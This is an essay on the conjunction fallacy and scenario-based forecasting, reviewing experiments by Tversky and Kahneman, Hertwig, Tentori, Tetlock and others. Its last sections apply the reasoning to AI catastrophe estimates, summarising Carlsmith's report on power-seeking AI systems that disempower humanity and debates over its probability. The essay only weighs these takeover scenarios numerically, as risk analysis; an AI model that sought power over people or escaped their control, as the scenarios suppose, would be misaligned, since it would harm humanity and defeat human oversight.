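To keep participants from reading "A" as "A and not B", Bonini, Tentori and Osherson offered bets on all three of "A", "A and B", and "A and not B" in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004). With "A and not B" already on the list, a cooperative speaker has no reason to use plain "A" to mean the same thing. They also reminded participants that "both events must happen" for a bet on a conjunction to pay, which rules out the union reading, "A or B". Because the bets avoid the word "probable", the experiment guards against all three misreadings.

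By the usual standard, the error became fairly uncommon. Hertwig and colleagues report that people put significantly more money on a conjunction than on plain "A" in only three or four of ten comparisons (they give both figures). They suggest that the reminder may have helped, but say that confirming this would require a comparison group that didn't see it.

Bonini and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which it is irrational to put any money on a conjunction if the same money could go on "A". If every winning dollar pays the same, someone who bets $10 on "A" has $10 on a winning bet when A is true. Someone who bets $6 on "A" and $2 on each of the two conjunctions has only $8 on winning bets, because only one of the conjunctions can come true. The second bettor wins a fifth less when A is true and still loses everything when A is false. The average violation rate by this standard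 was 76%.

That figure isn't comparable with the 85% for Linda. People who split their money this way may believe that "A" is the most probable statement and spread their bets out of habit, as they might when betting on horses. The figure does suggest that most people don't notice how the bets overlap, even with money at stake.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy: A misunderstanding about conjunction?*, used a problem that is even harder to misread. It states that Scandinavia has the greatest percentage of people in Europe with blond hair and blue eyes, but that every combination of hair and eye color occurs there. Participants imagined 100 Scandinavians picked at random and chose the most numerous group:

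- people who have blond hair;
- people who have blond hair and blue eyes;
- people who have blond hair and do not have blue eyes.

According to Hertwig and colleagues, 46% chose people with blond hair and blue eyes. Since 61% chose one of the two conjunctions, about 15% must have chosen people with blond hair but not blue eyes.

The usual misreadings don't explain these answers well. The question is about numbers, the list contains "and not", and "blond hair and blue eyes" describes one kind of person rather than a union of two groups. The answers of the 15% are puzzling, though, because the problem has just presented blue eyes as typical. These participants can't have been choosing the group that best resembled a typical Scandinavian. Perhaps they compared only the two smaller groups and overlooked the larger one that contains both.

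Tentori, Bonini and Osherson also asked participants whether the conjunction implied its parts. Most understood that it did, but still rated the conjunction more probable than one of its parts. People who agree that everyone in one group belongs to another, and still call the first group larger, come close to meeting Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a fallacy. However, people who answer such a question may be thinking about the overlap for the first time, which weakens this check.

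### Whether people read "and" as a union

Kahneman had suggested testing the union reading by having people mark their interpretation on a diagram. Hertwig and colleagues did this in Berlin with 119 people, mostly students. Each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. They then shaded the area that matched their estimate on a diagram of two overlapping circles, labeled "bank tellers" and "active feminists".

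| Description | Participants | Mean estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 30 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Feminist bank tellers | 30 | 8.4 | 4 |
| Bank tellers and active feminists | 59 | 21.8 | 7 |
| The same, people who shaded only the overlap | 45 | 10.2 | 5 |
| The same, people who shaded both circles | 14 | 59.1 | 68 |

The conjunction effect appeared with the wording "bank tellers and active feminists", and it seems to have come mostly from the 14 people who shaded both circles. Nearly half of those who read this wording asked the experimenter what "and" meant. All 30 people who read "feminist bank tellers" shaded the overlap or part of it.

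Hertwig and colleagues thought it unlikely that people had shaded the diagram to justify their estimates, because each person had seen only one description and so had no contradiction to explain. But the instructions may have caused a similar problem. People had to shade an area that matched a quantity, and some of those who read "feminist bank tellers" shaded only part of the overlap to show that the real number was smaller. Someone who treated the diagram as a scale in this way and had estimated 60 women out of 100 might have shaded a large area whatever they thought "and" meant.

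The sample was also too small to show that the effect disappears among people who read "and" as intended. Their average for the conjunction was 3.1 higher than the average for bank tellers, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 9. The 2021 replication, with 1,032 people and the same kind of wording, found a gap of 8.9 for Linda, which is just inside the Berlin interval.

That replication also suggests that the union reading is less common among English speakers taking part online. If 24% of them had read "and" as a union and given at least the average estimate for feminists (58.4), while the rest answered like the people who saw "and are" (19.6), the average for "and" would have been at least about 29, but it was 18.8. German may be more ambiguous here, or people may think harder about the wording when they have an experimenter to ask.

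Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two new experiments using Hertwig's procedure for checking interpretations. They reported that their results "overtly contradict" his group's data and claims. The later chapter on the fallacy lists diagram checks among the controls under which the error remained common. It also cites a 1986 study by Crandall and Greenfield, in which training people to tell true conjunctions from other uses of "and" did not get rid of the error. If the ambiguity of "and" were the main cause, such training should have helped a lot.

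### Whether people read "and" as a causal claim

The union reading makes no sense for the smoking problem, because a tax rise and a fall in smoking aren't groups of people. Hertwig and colleagues accept this, but argue that "and" can also suggest a cause or an order of events. "They got married and she got pregnant" reports the same two events as "She got pregnant and they got married", but suggests a different order. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that listeners strengthen "p and q" where they can, first to "p and then q", then to "p and therefore q", and finally to "p, and p is the cause of q". Children seem to do this less than adults. Noveck and Chevaux found they were less likely to infer an order from sentences such as "Laurent went to the hospital and broke his ankle".

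A causal reading could lead people to estimate a conditional probability, in this case the chance that smoking falls if the tax rises. Some people may have done the same in the problem about heart attacks. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a tax rise, and smoking has a 40% chance of falling if the tax rises and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance that smoking falls is then 19% (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the chance of both events is 12% (0.3 × 0.4), but someone who estimates the conditional probability will say 40%.

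Hertwig and colleagues gave 80 Berlin students a German version of the smoking problem to see whether they understood the statement causally. Sixty-four (80%) chose the conjunction. The students then imagined that they had read the statement in a newspaper and were telling colleagues about it, and ranked four wordings by how well each matched their understanding. One wording used plain "and", and the other three followed Levinson's list.

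| Wording ranked as the best match | Broke the rule | Obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "and" | 29 | 14 |
| "And then", "and therefore" or "is the cause" | 35 | 2 |

Hertwig and colleagues emphasize that more than half of those who broke the conjunction rule preferred a causal or temporal wording, compared with 2 of the 16 who obeyed it. Another 50 students who had not judged any probabilities chose such wordings about as often (54%), so people weren't just inventing an excuse for their answers.

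But of the 43 students who thought plain "and" was the best match, 29 (67%) still broke the rule. The rate among the others was 95%, so the reading may matter, but most students would still have made the error if everyone with a causal reading were excluded.

Counting the other 35 as having misunderstood has a more basic problem. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" is true only if the tax rises and smoking falls, so it can't be more probable than the plain conjunction or than "smoking falls". The same is true of "and then". A reading would excuse the answer only if it turned the tax rise into an assumption, as in "if the tax rises, smoking falls", and none of the four wordings contained "if".

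Hertwig and colleagues tested the conditional interpretation more directly in their last experiment. Forty-nine students estimated the probability that the tobacco tax would rise and smoking would fall. Another 49 were told to assume the tax would rise and estimated the probability that smoking would fall. Both groups also answered a question about whether people's teeth would reveal their social status after public health insurance stopped covering dental treatment.

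| Average estimate | Both events | Second event, assuming the first |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax and smoking | 26.1% | 27.0% |
| Dental insurance and teeth | 59.6% | 59.1% |

The tobacco result is weak evidence, because nobody estimated the chance of the tax rise. If students thought a rise was 80% likely, the correct estimate for both events would be about 22%, and groups of this size can't reliably detect a five-point difference. The dental result is more convincing. If students thought there was a 50% chance that insurance would stop covering dental care, their estimate for both events should have been about 30%, half the estimate they gave. Unless they thought the change was nearly certain, they seem to have ignored the chance that it wouldn't happen.

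### What the two sides still dispute

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson had anticipated the conditional explanation and rejected it as a defense. In their view, evaluating a conjunction through the conditional probability "merely indicates the reasoner's path to fallacy". Anyone who wants their estimates to obey probability theory shouldn't judge a conjunction this way, because the conditional probability can be higher than the probability of the second event alone.

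Hertwig and colleagues disagreed, arguing that readers are expected to look for connections between clauses, that a causal reading is reasonable, and that experimenters have more responsibility than ordinary speakers to make themselves clear. Unlike a listener in a conversation, a participant in an experiment can't ask what "and" means.

Each side's explanation could fit a different student. One student might misread the badly worded statement about teeth as asking what would happen if the insurance changed, and clearer wording would fix that answer. Another might understand that both events have to happen but find it hard to estimate them together, and mistakenly give the figure for the second event assuming the first. Both would write down about 59%, so the last experiment can't distinguish them. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson's question about implication could in principle, because only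 the second student should agree that the statement would be false if the insurance stayed the same.

The difference also affects what people would pay for a bet. In the invented example, a ticket worth $100 if the tax rises and smoking falls has a fair price of $12. Someone who judges by the conditional probability might pay $40 and would lose money on average, even if their reading was reasonable. But the wording is hardly unclear if the ticket states that both events must happen, as Bonini and colleagues' bets did.

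The groups also disagree about how often people read "and" as a union, and about how robust the error is. Hertwig and colleagues write of its "feebleness" because the error depends on whether people rank or estimate, whether the list has fillers, and how the question is worded. Tentori and Crupi reply that researchers have tried many ways to prevent misreadings and that none has eliminated the error.

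The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Hertwig and colleagues accept that some of the 29 students who broke the rule with a plain reading may have made a genuine error. Tentori and Crupi credit the critics with improving experiments, and the later chapter accepts that rates in the original problems were "somewhat inflated", though Hertwig and colleagues would say "quite inflated".

### What lowers the rate

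Hertwig and colleagues repeated the Scandinavia problem with 76 German speakers at a summer camp in Sweden. This time participants estimated how many of the 100 people belonged to each group instead of choosing the largest. They also estimated how many had blue eyes. All but 17% gave a lower estimate for "blond hair and blue eyes" than for either "blond hair" or "blue eyes".

This figure isn't quite comparable to the 61% in the original study, which included people who chose the group without blue eyes. But it is also far below the 46% who chose blond hair and blue eyes. Other comparisons between the two tasks show a similar drop, including one by Steven Sloman and colleagues that used "who" to avoid the union reading.

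| Problem, with all questions about frequencies | Ranked groups or chose the largest | Estimated each group |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinavians with blond hair and blue eyes | 61% | 17% |
| Women like Linda, with "who" (Sloman and colleagues) | 69.9% | 33.3% |
| Women like Linda, with "and" (Hertwig, 1995) | 84% | 13% |

Hertwig and colleagues cite Wedell and Moro (2008) for similar findings. Sloman and colleagues suggested that ranking produces more errors because it forces people who think two groups are equally large to put one first. This explanation is less likely for the Scandinavia problem, where people are told outright that some blond people don't have blue eyes. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1985 that people asked to rank statements on some evidence may judge how acceptable the evidence makes each one. That could apply to the Linda problem, but not to a question about which group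 has the most people.

Whatever the reason, estimating numbers stopped most people at the summer camp from making a smaller group larger than the whole, but it didn't make their estimates consistent. On average they estimated that 39.8 Scandinavians in 100 had blond hair and blue eyes, and that 29.9 had blond hair but not blue eyes. Everyone with blond hair belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the average estimate for blond hair should have been 69.7. It was 55.6, about 14 lower.

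Payment gives less consistent results. Sides and colleagues found that betting made no difference, whereas Charness, Karni and Levin found significantly fewer errors on the Linda problem with small payments. The two kinds of payment work differently because Linda is fictional. A bet on smoking in Texas pays according to what happens, and the bettor may never learn that one choice was better. In the Linda problem, experimenters can pay only for the answer they count as correct, so participants learn that there is one and may look for a trick.

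Even when researchers control for misreadings, the rate of the fallacy depends heavily on the task. When people choose or rank, it is about 60% to 70% in the Scandinavia problem, in Sloman's version of Linda, and among the Berlin students who read "and" plainly. When they estimate numbers, it is 17% in the Scandinavia problem and 33% in Sloman's version. The chapter on the fallacy concludes that the error can easily affect more than half of judgments, given careful wording and "a suitable scenario", meaning one where the added detail is probable and the evidence supports it. A writer who wants a story to be convincing has reason to choose the same kind of detail.

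## Does the effect reach forecasts? The Poland experiment and later studies of scenarios

Professional forecasters can also find a detailed story more probable than the outcome it leads to. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

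One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" in the same year. Poland was then under martial law, and Western governments had worried since 1980 that Soviet troops might invade. Each person picked one of nine answers: less than .01%, .1%, .5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more.

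Both groups thought a break in relations very unlikely, but the group that read about the invasion gave significantly higher estimates. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, which produced a smaller difference. In April of the same year, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered several similar questions, including one about a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Added detail | Estimate without the detail | Estimate with it |
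|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | .14% | .47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption (forecasters) | Dramatic increase in oil prices | .22% | .36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These figures are geometric means. Researchers multiply the n answers together and take the nth root, which limits the influence of a few high answers. If three people answer .1%, .1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.4% and the geometric mean is about .46%.

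The forecasters' .14% is close to the second-lowest answer on the scale and their .47% is close to the third-lowest, so a typical forecaster who read about Poland answered a little less than one step higher than one who didn't. That is still a threefold difference in probability, which could matter a lot to someone planning for a crisis. The exact size of the gap depends on what number stands for "less than .01%", but its statistical significance doesn't, because Tversky and Kahneman used a test based only on the order of the answers.

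### What the forecasters could have misunderstood

Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so participants had no reason to take "a suspension of relations" to mean "a suspension without an invasion". They are also unlikely to have been rating plausibility in the everyday sense, because they answered on a numerical scale and few people would describe a story as 0.5% plausible.

The union reading is harder to rule out. "A Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" lists two events, and a hurried reader could take the question to be about the chance of either one. Someone who thought an invasion 1% likely would then have to answer at least 1%.

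The other two questions suggest that this isn't the main explanation. In the flood question, the earthquake causes the flood, so there is no "and" to misread. In the oil question, a union would include every case in which oil prices rose dramatically, whatever happened to consumption. Oil prices had risen sharply twice in the previous ten years, so forecasters who read the question that way would probably have given a probability much higher than .36%.

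Some forecasters may have estimated the probability of a break given a Soviet invasion. Most can't have done this unless they thought an invasion would almost never lead to a break. But a minority could have raised the group's geometric mean. If just under a quarter answered 25% for this reason, and the rest answered like the people who saw no mention of Poland, the mean would rise from .14% to .47%. A minority that small probably wouldn't have produced such a clear result on the test of order, though, because that test ignores how far apart the answers are.

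Tversky and Kahneman suggested a related explanation that doesn't depend on misreading. As in the heart attack problem, people may anchor on the probability of the effect given the cause. A forecaster who thinks a break would be 25% likely after an invasion, and knows that an invasion is itself unlikely, would then adjust down from 25%, but not far enough.

The detail could also have worked as a reminder. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that reading about the earthquake had reminded students of a way a devastating flood could happen. They explained the smaller oil effect the same way. People asked about a 30% drop in oil consumption are likely to think of a price increase on their own, so mentioning one adds little. Tversky and Kahneman were speculating after seeing the results, but the explanation agrees with their finding that a motive makes a crime seem more likely mainly when it isn't the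 first motive that comes to mind.

If the scenario raised estimates only by reminding people of a possible cause, the higher estimate might be the better one. A third group could have helped test this by estimating the chance of a break "for any reason, including a Russian invasion of Poland". If the reminder explanation is right, this group should give at least .47%. If it gave clearly less, the reminder couldn't explain the gap, and there would be a stronger case that the story itself had misled people.

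### Which estimate was wrong

The two groups' figures can't both be right, but the gap between them doesn't show which was further from the truth.

Suppose a very well-informed analyst in 1982 would have given a 1% chance of an invasion, a 30% chance of a break if there was one, and a 0.1% chance of a break otherwise. Then

P(invasion and break) = 1% × 30% = .30%

P(break) = .30% + 99% × 0.1% = .40%, to two decimal places.

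On these figures, the group that read about Poland overestimated by a factor of about 1.6, and the other group underestimated by a factor of almost three. Most of the gap between the groups would come from people underestimating the simple outcome.

Other assumptions lead to different conclusions, and the experiment fits all of them equally well.

| Invasion | Break if invasion | Break otherwise | Both events (forecasters said .47%) | Break (forecasters said .14%) |
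|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | .10% | .30%: estimate 1.6 times too high | .40%: estimate 2.9 times too low |
| .2% | 30% | .08% | .06%: estimate 7.8 times too high | .14%: estimate correct |
| 2% | 25% | .10% | .50%: estimate about right | .60%: estimate 4.3 times too low |

Both groups could also have estimated too high, or both too low. The rule implies only that the two estimates are out of line with each other by a factor of at least 3.4 (.47 divided by .14). Dividing the longer estimate by four, as Yudkowsky advises, would move it closer to the truth in the second row and further away in the other two.

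The outcome doesn't settle the matter either. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, but people who gave these events a probability of .47% or .14% already expected that. Researchers would need hundreds of comparable forecasts to tell whether events that people put at about .5% happen more or less often than that.

It would have been more useful to ask other groups how likely the invasion was, and how likely a break was if it happened. Their estimates could have been wrong too, but multiplying them would have given a rough figure for both events together. If forecasters had put the invasion at 1% and a break after it at 30%, that figure would be .3%. The .47% would then look somewhat high, and the .14% much too low.

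### One likely chain and many unlikely routes

There is some independent reason to suspect the shorter estimate. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported how people bet on draws from bags of red and white marbles. Three of the bets were:

- to draw a red marble once from a bag in which half are red, which has a 50% chance;
- to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 0.9⁷ or 48% chance;
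- to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, which has a 1 − 0.9⁷ or 52% chance.

People tended to prefer the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet that needed only one success in seven, although the actual chances of winning ran in the opposite order. The whole run looks safe because each step does, and people don't notice how seven poor chances add up in the last bet.

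Tversky and Kahneman cited this work as one of two reasons why relying mainly on scenarios to assess probabilities can be "highly misleading." A plan's success makes a good scenario when it depends on a series of likely steps. Its failure is harder to tell as a story because it can happen in many ways, each unlikely. People who judge by scenarios therefore tend to overestimate the plan's chance of success.

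A break in diplomatic relations is an outcome of the second kind. If it could happen in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of .02%, its total probability would be about .4%, but a forecaster who considered the ways one at a time might dismiss them all. This makes it more plausible that the .14% estimate was too low. Bar-Hillel's result has less bearing on the estimate for the longer scenario, because nobody considered an invasion of Poland a likely step.

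Their other reason was the conjunction error itself. A lawyer who doesn't know the motive or the method can strengthen a case by guessing them, because the guesses make the story more coherent, even though each one can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Political analysts can similarly improve a scenario by adding plausible causes and typical consequences.

Tversky and Kahneman wanted forecasters to keep using scenarios, which they thought could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability. For instance, the forecasters who gave the invasion and the break together a probability of .47% were committed to giving at least that much to a break for any reason. If they had worked out this minimum and compared it with the other group's estimate, they would have found the disagreement.

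### What happens when people list the possibilities

Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a theory around the idea that people forget cases nobody has mentioned. In *Support Theory* (1994) they proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. People weigh the support for a description H against the support for its alternative A:

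judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Suppose "a break in relations" has a support of 1 and "no break" has 99, which gives 1%. Unpacking the description, by changing it to "a break over Poland, over arms control, or for any other reason", might raise the support to 3. The judged probability then becomes 3/102, or about 2.9%, although the event is exactly the same. Unpacking the alternative has the reverse effect. If people think of several specific reasons why relations would survive, and support for "no break" goes up to 199, the original 1% falls to 0.5%.

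The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed both predictions. For example, people think someone is more likely to have died from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes". People may take the longer description as a hint that those causes are important, so Tversky and Koehler also ran a test that ruled out such hints. People took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

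When people judge just two possibilities, such as a break and no break, their estimates usually add up to 100%. The total exceeds 100% when they divide one of those possibilities into parts. The excess is smaller when they estimate frequencies rather than probabilities, so asking for frequencies reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, as with conjunctions.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. Physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to discount diagnoses and outcomes that the question left unspecified. In a study of 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people, some first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area, while others went through the possibilities inside it. The first group thought it more likely that the person was outside the area.

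Unpacking differs from what Tversky and Kahneman did in Istanbul. An unpacked description joins the possibilities with "or" and covers the same event as before, whereas their scenario joined the invasion and the suspension of relations with "and", which describes a narrower event. The theory is relevant to the forecasts mainly because it suggests that a bare description such as "a suspension of relations" gets too little support, since people don't think of all the ways it could happen.

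But the more specific estimates aren't necessarily right. In the phone number test, the percentages added up to more than 100%, so they must have been too high on average. A forecaster who goes through the possibilities one by one might replace an estimate that is too low with a total that is too high.

More detail doesn't always raise an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared lists of typical examples with lists of atypical ones. The typical examples made no difference, and the atypical ones lowered the estimates. Support theory in its original form can't explain the lower estimates, because it assumes that each example adds support or leaves it unchanged. Perhaps people who see a list of atypical examples judge the whole category by them.

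In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) also found that more detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

These results suggest that a detail raises an estimate most when it is a convincing possibility that people had overlooked. That would explain why Poland made a bigger difference than oil prices. A scenario padded with remote or obvious details might even seem less likely than a short one. However, Sloman and colleagues, like Redden and Frederick, studied lists of ways something could happen, and people might respond differently to a story in which several things all happen.

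### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

In a project that lasted almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through whole sets of scenarios, which is closer to how companies and governments use them. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, experts typically rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes of a political or economic question from 0 to 10, and Tetlock then waited to see what happened. He called theory-driven experts hedgehogs and more open-minded ones foxes, and the foxes generally predicted better.

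Tetlock tested scenario planning on experts who were forecasting whether Canada would break up and what would happen to the Japanese economy. Consultants who sell the technique claim that it cures overconfidence, because clients have to imagine how they could be wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan summarized the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

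An invented example shows how a careful person's probabilities could add up to more than 100%. An expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. They then imagine six ways it could break up. In one, Quebec secedes and the rest of the country holds together. In another, Alberta drifts towards the United States. Each seems possible, so the expert gives each a modest 13%. The six add up to 78%, and with the 80% for a united Canada, the total is 158%.

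No single scenario in this example breaks the conjunction rule, because 13% is less than the 20% the expert first gave to any breakup. The mistake shows up only when someone adds the scenarios' probabilities together. An expert can therefore check that each scenario is less probable than the outcome it leads to and still be badly inconsistent.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't fix the error either. If the expert divides everything by 1.58, a breakup gets 49% and a united Canada 51%. The chance of a breakup has then more than doubled from the original 20%, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. The expert needs to go back to the 20% and split it among the six scenarios, or find a reason to change it.

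Tetlock's study has an advantage over the Istanbul experiment because the same people gave all the estimates and he could compare them with events. The exercise led experts to give higher probabilities to things that didn't happen, so their detailed estimates seem to have been less accurate.

The accuracy result is less secure than the consistency result. The total of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened, but the accuracy result depends on what happened in just two countries. Canada stayed together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, experts who raised their estimates of a breakup after imagining scenarios might have looked more accurate.

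Foxes who specialized in the country concerned erred most. Tetlock's account helps explain why. As people turn a vague idea such as "Canada breaks up" into specific stories, the images become vivid, the plots become plausible, and the other possibilities become harder to keep in mind. Specialists know enough to write good plots, and foxes are willing to entertain them. Hedgehogs did better here because they scoffed at unusual scenarios.

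Scoffing isn't much of a remedy, since hedgehogs were worse forecasters overall. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts on world politics who had strong theoretical commitments and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently. A habit of scoffing protects someone from an implausible scenario about Canada, but it may also lead them to dismiss a real danger.

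Caplan concluded that it isn't very hard to make people too open-minded, and that scenario consultants are themselves overconfident about their method. Tetlock's results support him on probability estimates. A company might still gain from a scenario exercise that made its managers' estimates less accurate, if it also led them to prepare for something they would otherwise have ignored.

### Single scenarios and trained forecasters

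Planners often work from one scenario instead of a set. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), a policy paper on the use of scenarios in government, warns that this makes anchoring more likely, because people treat the first estimate of a risk as the basis for all later ones. It adds that such biases can distort estimates at every stage, from the intelligence analyst who writes the scenario to the official who plans around it. This is a reasonable inference from laboratory research on judgment, but the paper doesn't test it on planners.

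The two dangers call for somewhat different precautions. Someone with a single scenario should ask how else the outcome could happen, since those other routes account for the rest of its probability. If there are many scenarios, they should check that the scenarios' probabilities don't add up to more than is reasonable for the outcome.

Forecasters can learn to make such checks. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting tournament that gave participants less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught people to identify what drives events, question their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases. It also warned them against two mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made with Canada: giving the options probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, and predicting too much change.

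Collins notes that there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls this program a rare exception. His assessment covers both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed. The forecasters who learned to imagine more futures also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100%, and the second lesson may account for most of the improvement.

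## What logic alone says about a detailed AI catastrophe story

The conjunction rule implies that a story in which AI causes a catastrophe can't be more probable than the catastrophe itself. Each detail that isn't certain given the rest of the story makes the story less probable.

But the rule doesn't make the catastrophe itself improbable. Suppose there are ten stories about how AI could cause one, each with a 2% chance, and no two of them can both come true. The chance of a catastrophe is then at least 20%, and exactly 20% if there are no other ways it could happen. Someone who calls each story very unlikely is right, but they can't conclude that the catastrophe is very unlikely. (If the stories can overlap, adding them counts some cases twice. Ten independent stories at 2% each give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.)

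Making one story more specific doesn't change the total probability of catastrophe. If a story involves a cyberattack in 2029, naming the month might cut its probability from 2% to 0.2%, but the same story with the attack in other months still accounts for the other 1.8%.

People who plan for only one story can also misjudge what a precaution achieves. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, warns that a measure against one scenario may worsen another. For example, restricting access to powerful models might prevent some disasters but help a few people concentrate power. If the restriction cut one of the ten stories from 2% to 1% and raised another from 2% to 4%, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 20% to 21%.

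### Carlsmith's six conditions

A skeptic can avoid this problem by arguing that every path to catastrophe requires the same series of uncertain steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, set out such a series in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), although he did so to explain why he was worried.

His report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the probability that each of six conditions would be met by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had been.

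| Condition | Estimate | Product so far | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialized systems may do the same work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
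| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | The future these systems create may be a good one |

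None of the six estimates is below 40%, but their product is only about 5%. Multiplying them is valid because Carlsmith made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Anyone who now considers the first condition certain and keeps his other figures would get about 8%.

Carlsmith warned that these numbers were unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high figures for each condition, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

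He also called the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six conditions) + P(catastrophe although at least one fails).

People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He left out catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, such as those in which it gives dangerous power to the wrong people, so even a skeptic who accepts all his figures has no estimate for AI catastrophes in general.

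Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects comments from 12 reviewers, some added later. Five put the overall probability above his 5%, and seven put it below. The philosopher David Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, mainly because he put the third condition at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) put it above 77%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 30% for the six conditions together and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, which leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for other paths.

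The company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Their median estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three conditions and much lower for the last three, including 5% for humanity losing power. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. These figures can differ because the median of many people's products doesn't have to equal the product of their medians. Breaking the argument into steps at least shows where they disagreed with Carlsmith. They thought such systems were more likely to be built, but also that people were more likely to prevent or survive the damage.

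### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2007 Yudkowsky told readers to treat every detail in a forecast as a burden. By 2016 he was also warning them against making an event look improbable by dividing it into steps. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes people who list stages, give each a probability, multiply the probabilities, and defend the tiny result by citing the conjunction fallacy.

His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 74%.

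Yudkowsky's first and main criticism was that people multiply probabilities without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose an event needs five steps and each looks 50% likely when considered alone. Multiplying gives

0.5⁵ = about 3%.

If the first step raises the chance of each later one to 80%, the product is

0.5 × 0.8⁴ = about 20%.

The original 50% figures could all have been correct. If each later step has an 80% chance when the first happens and a 20% chance when it doesn't, its overall chance is 50%. Multiplying those overall chances gives the wrong answer because the steps tend to happen together.

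One step can also make later ones less likely. If the first reduced the chance of each later one to 30%, the product would be 0.4%. Carlsmith's argument could involve both kinds of link. If safe systems are hard to build, harmful failures become more likely, but a failure that costs a trillion dollars could frighten governments into acting. So a skeptic can't assume that the steps are independent, but the links between them may lower the total as well as raise it.

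Carlsmith had already made his estimates conditional, but Yudkowsky thought people who know they should do this still don't adjust far enough. It's hard to imagine how much several surprises would change one's view of the world, as Carlsmith acknowledged in his report. He later said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth condition, because whatever caused a trillion dollars of damage might also make a complete loss of control more likely. Doubling that figure to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

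The second criticism is that some listed stages may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention but, as the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* points out, Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

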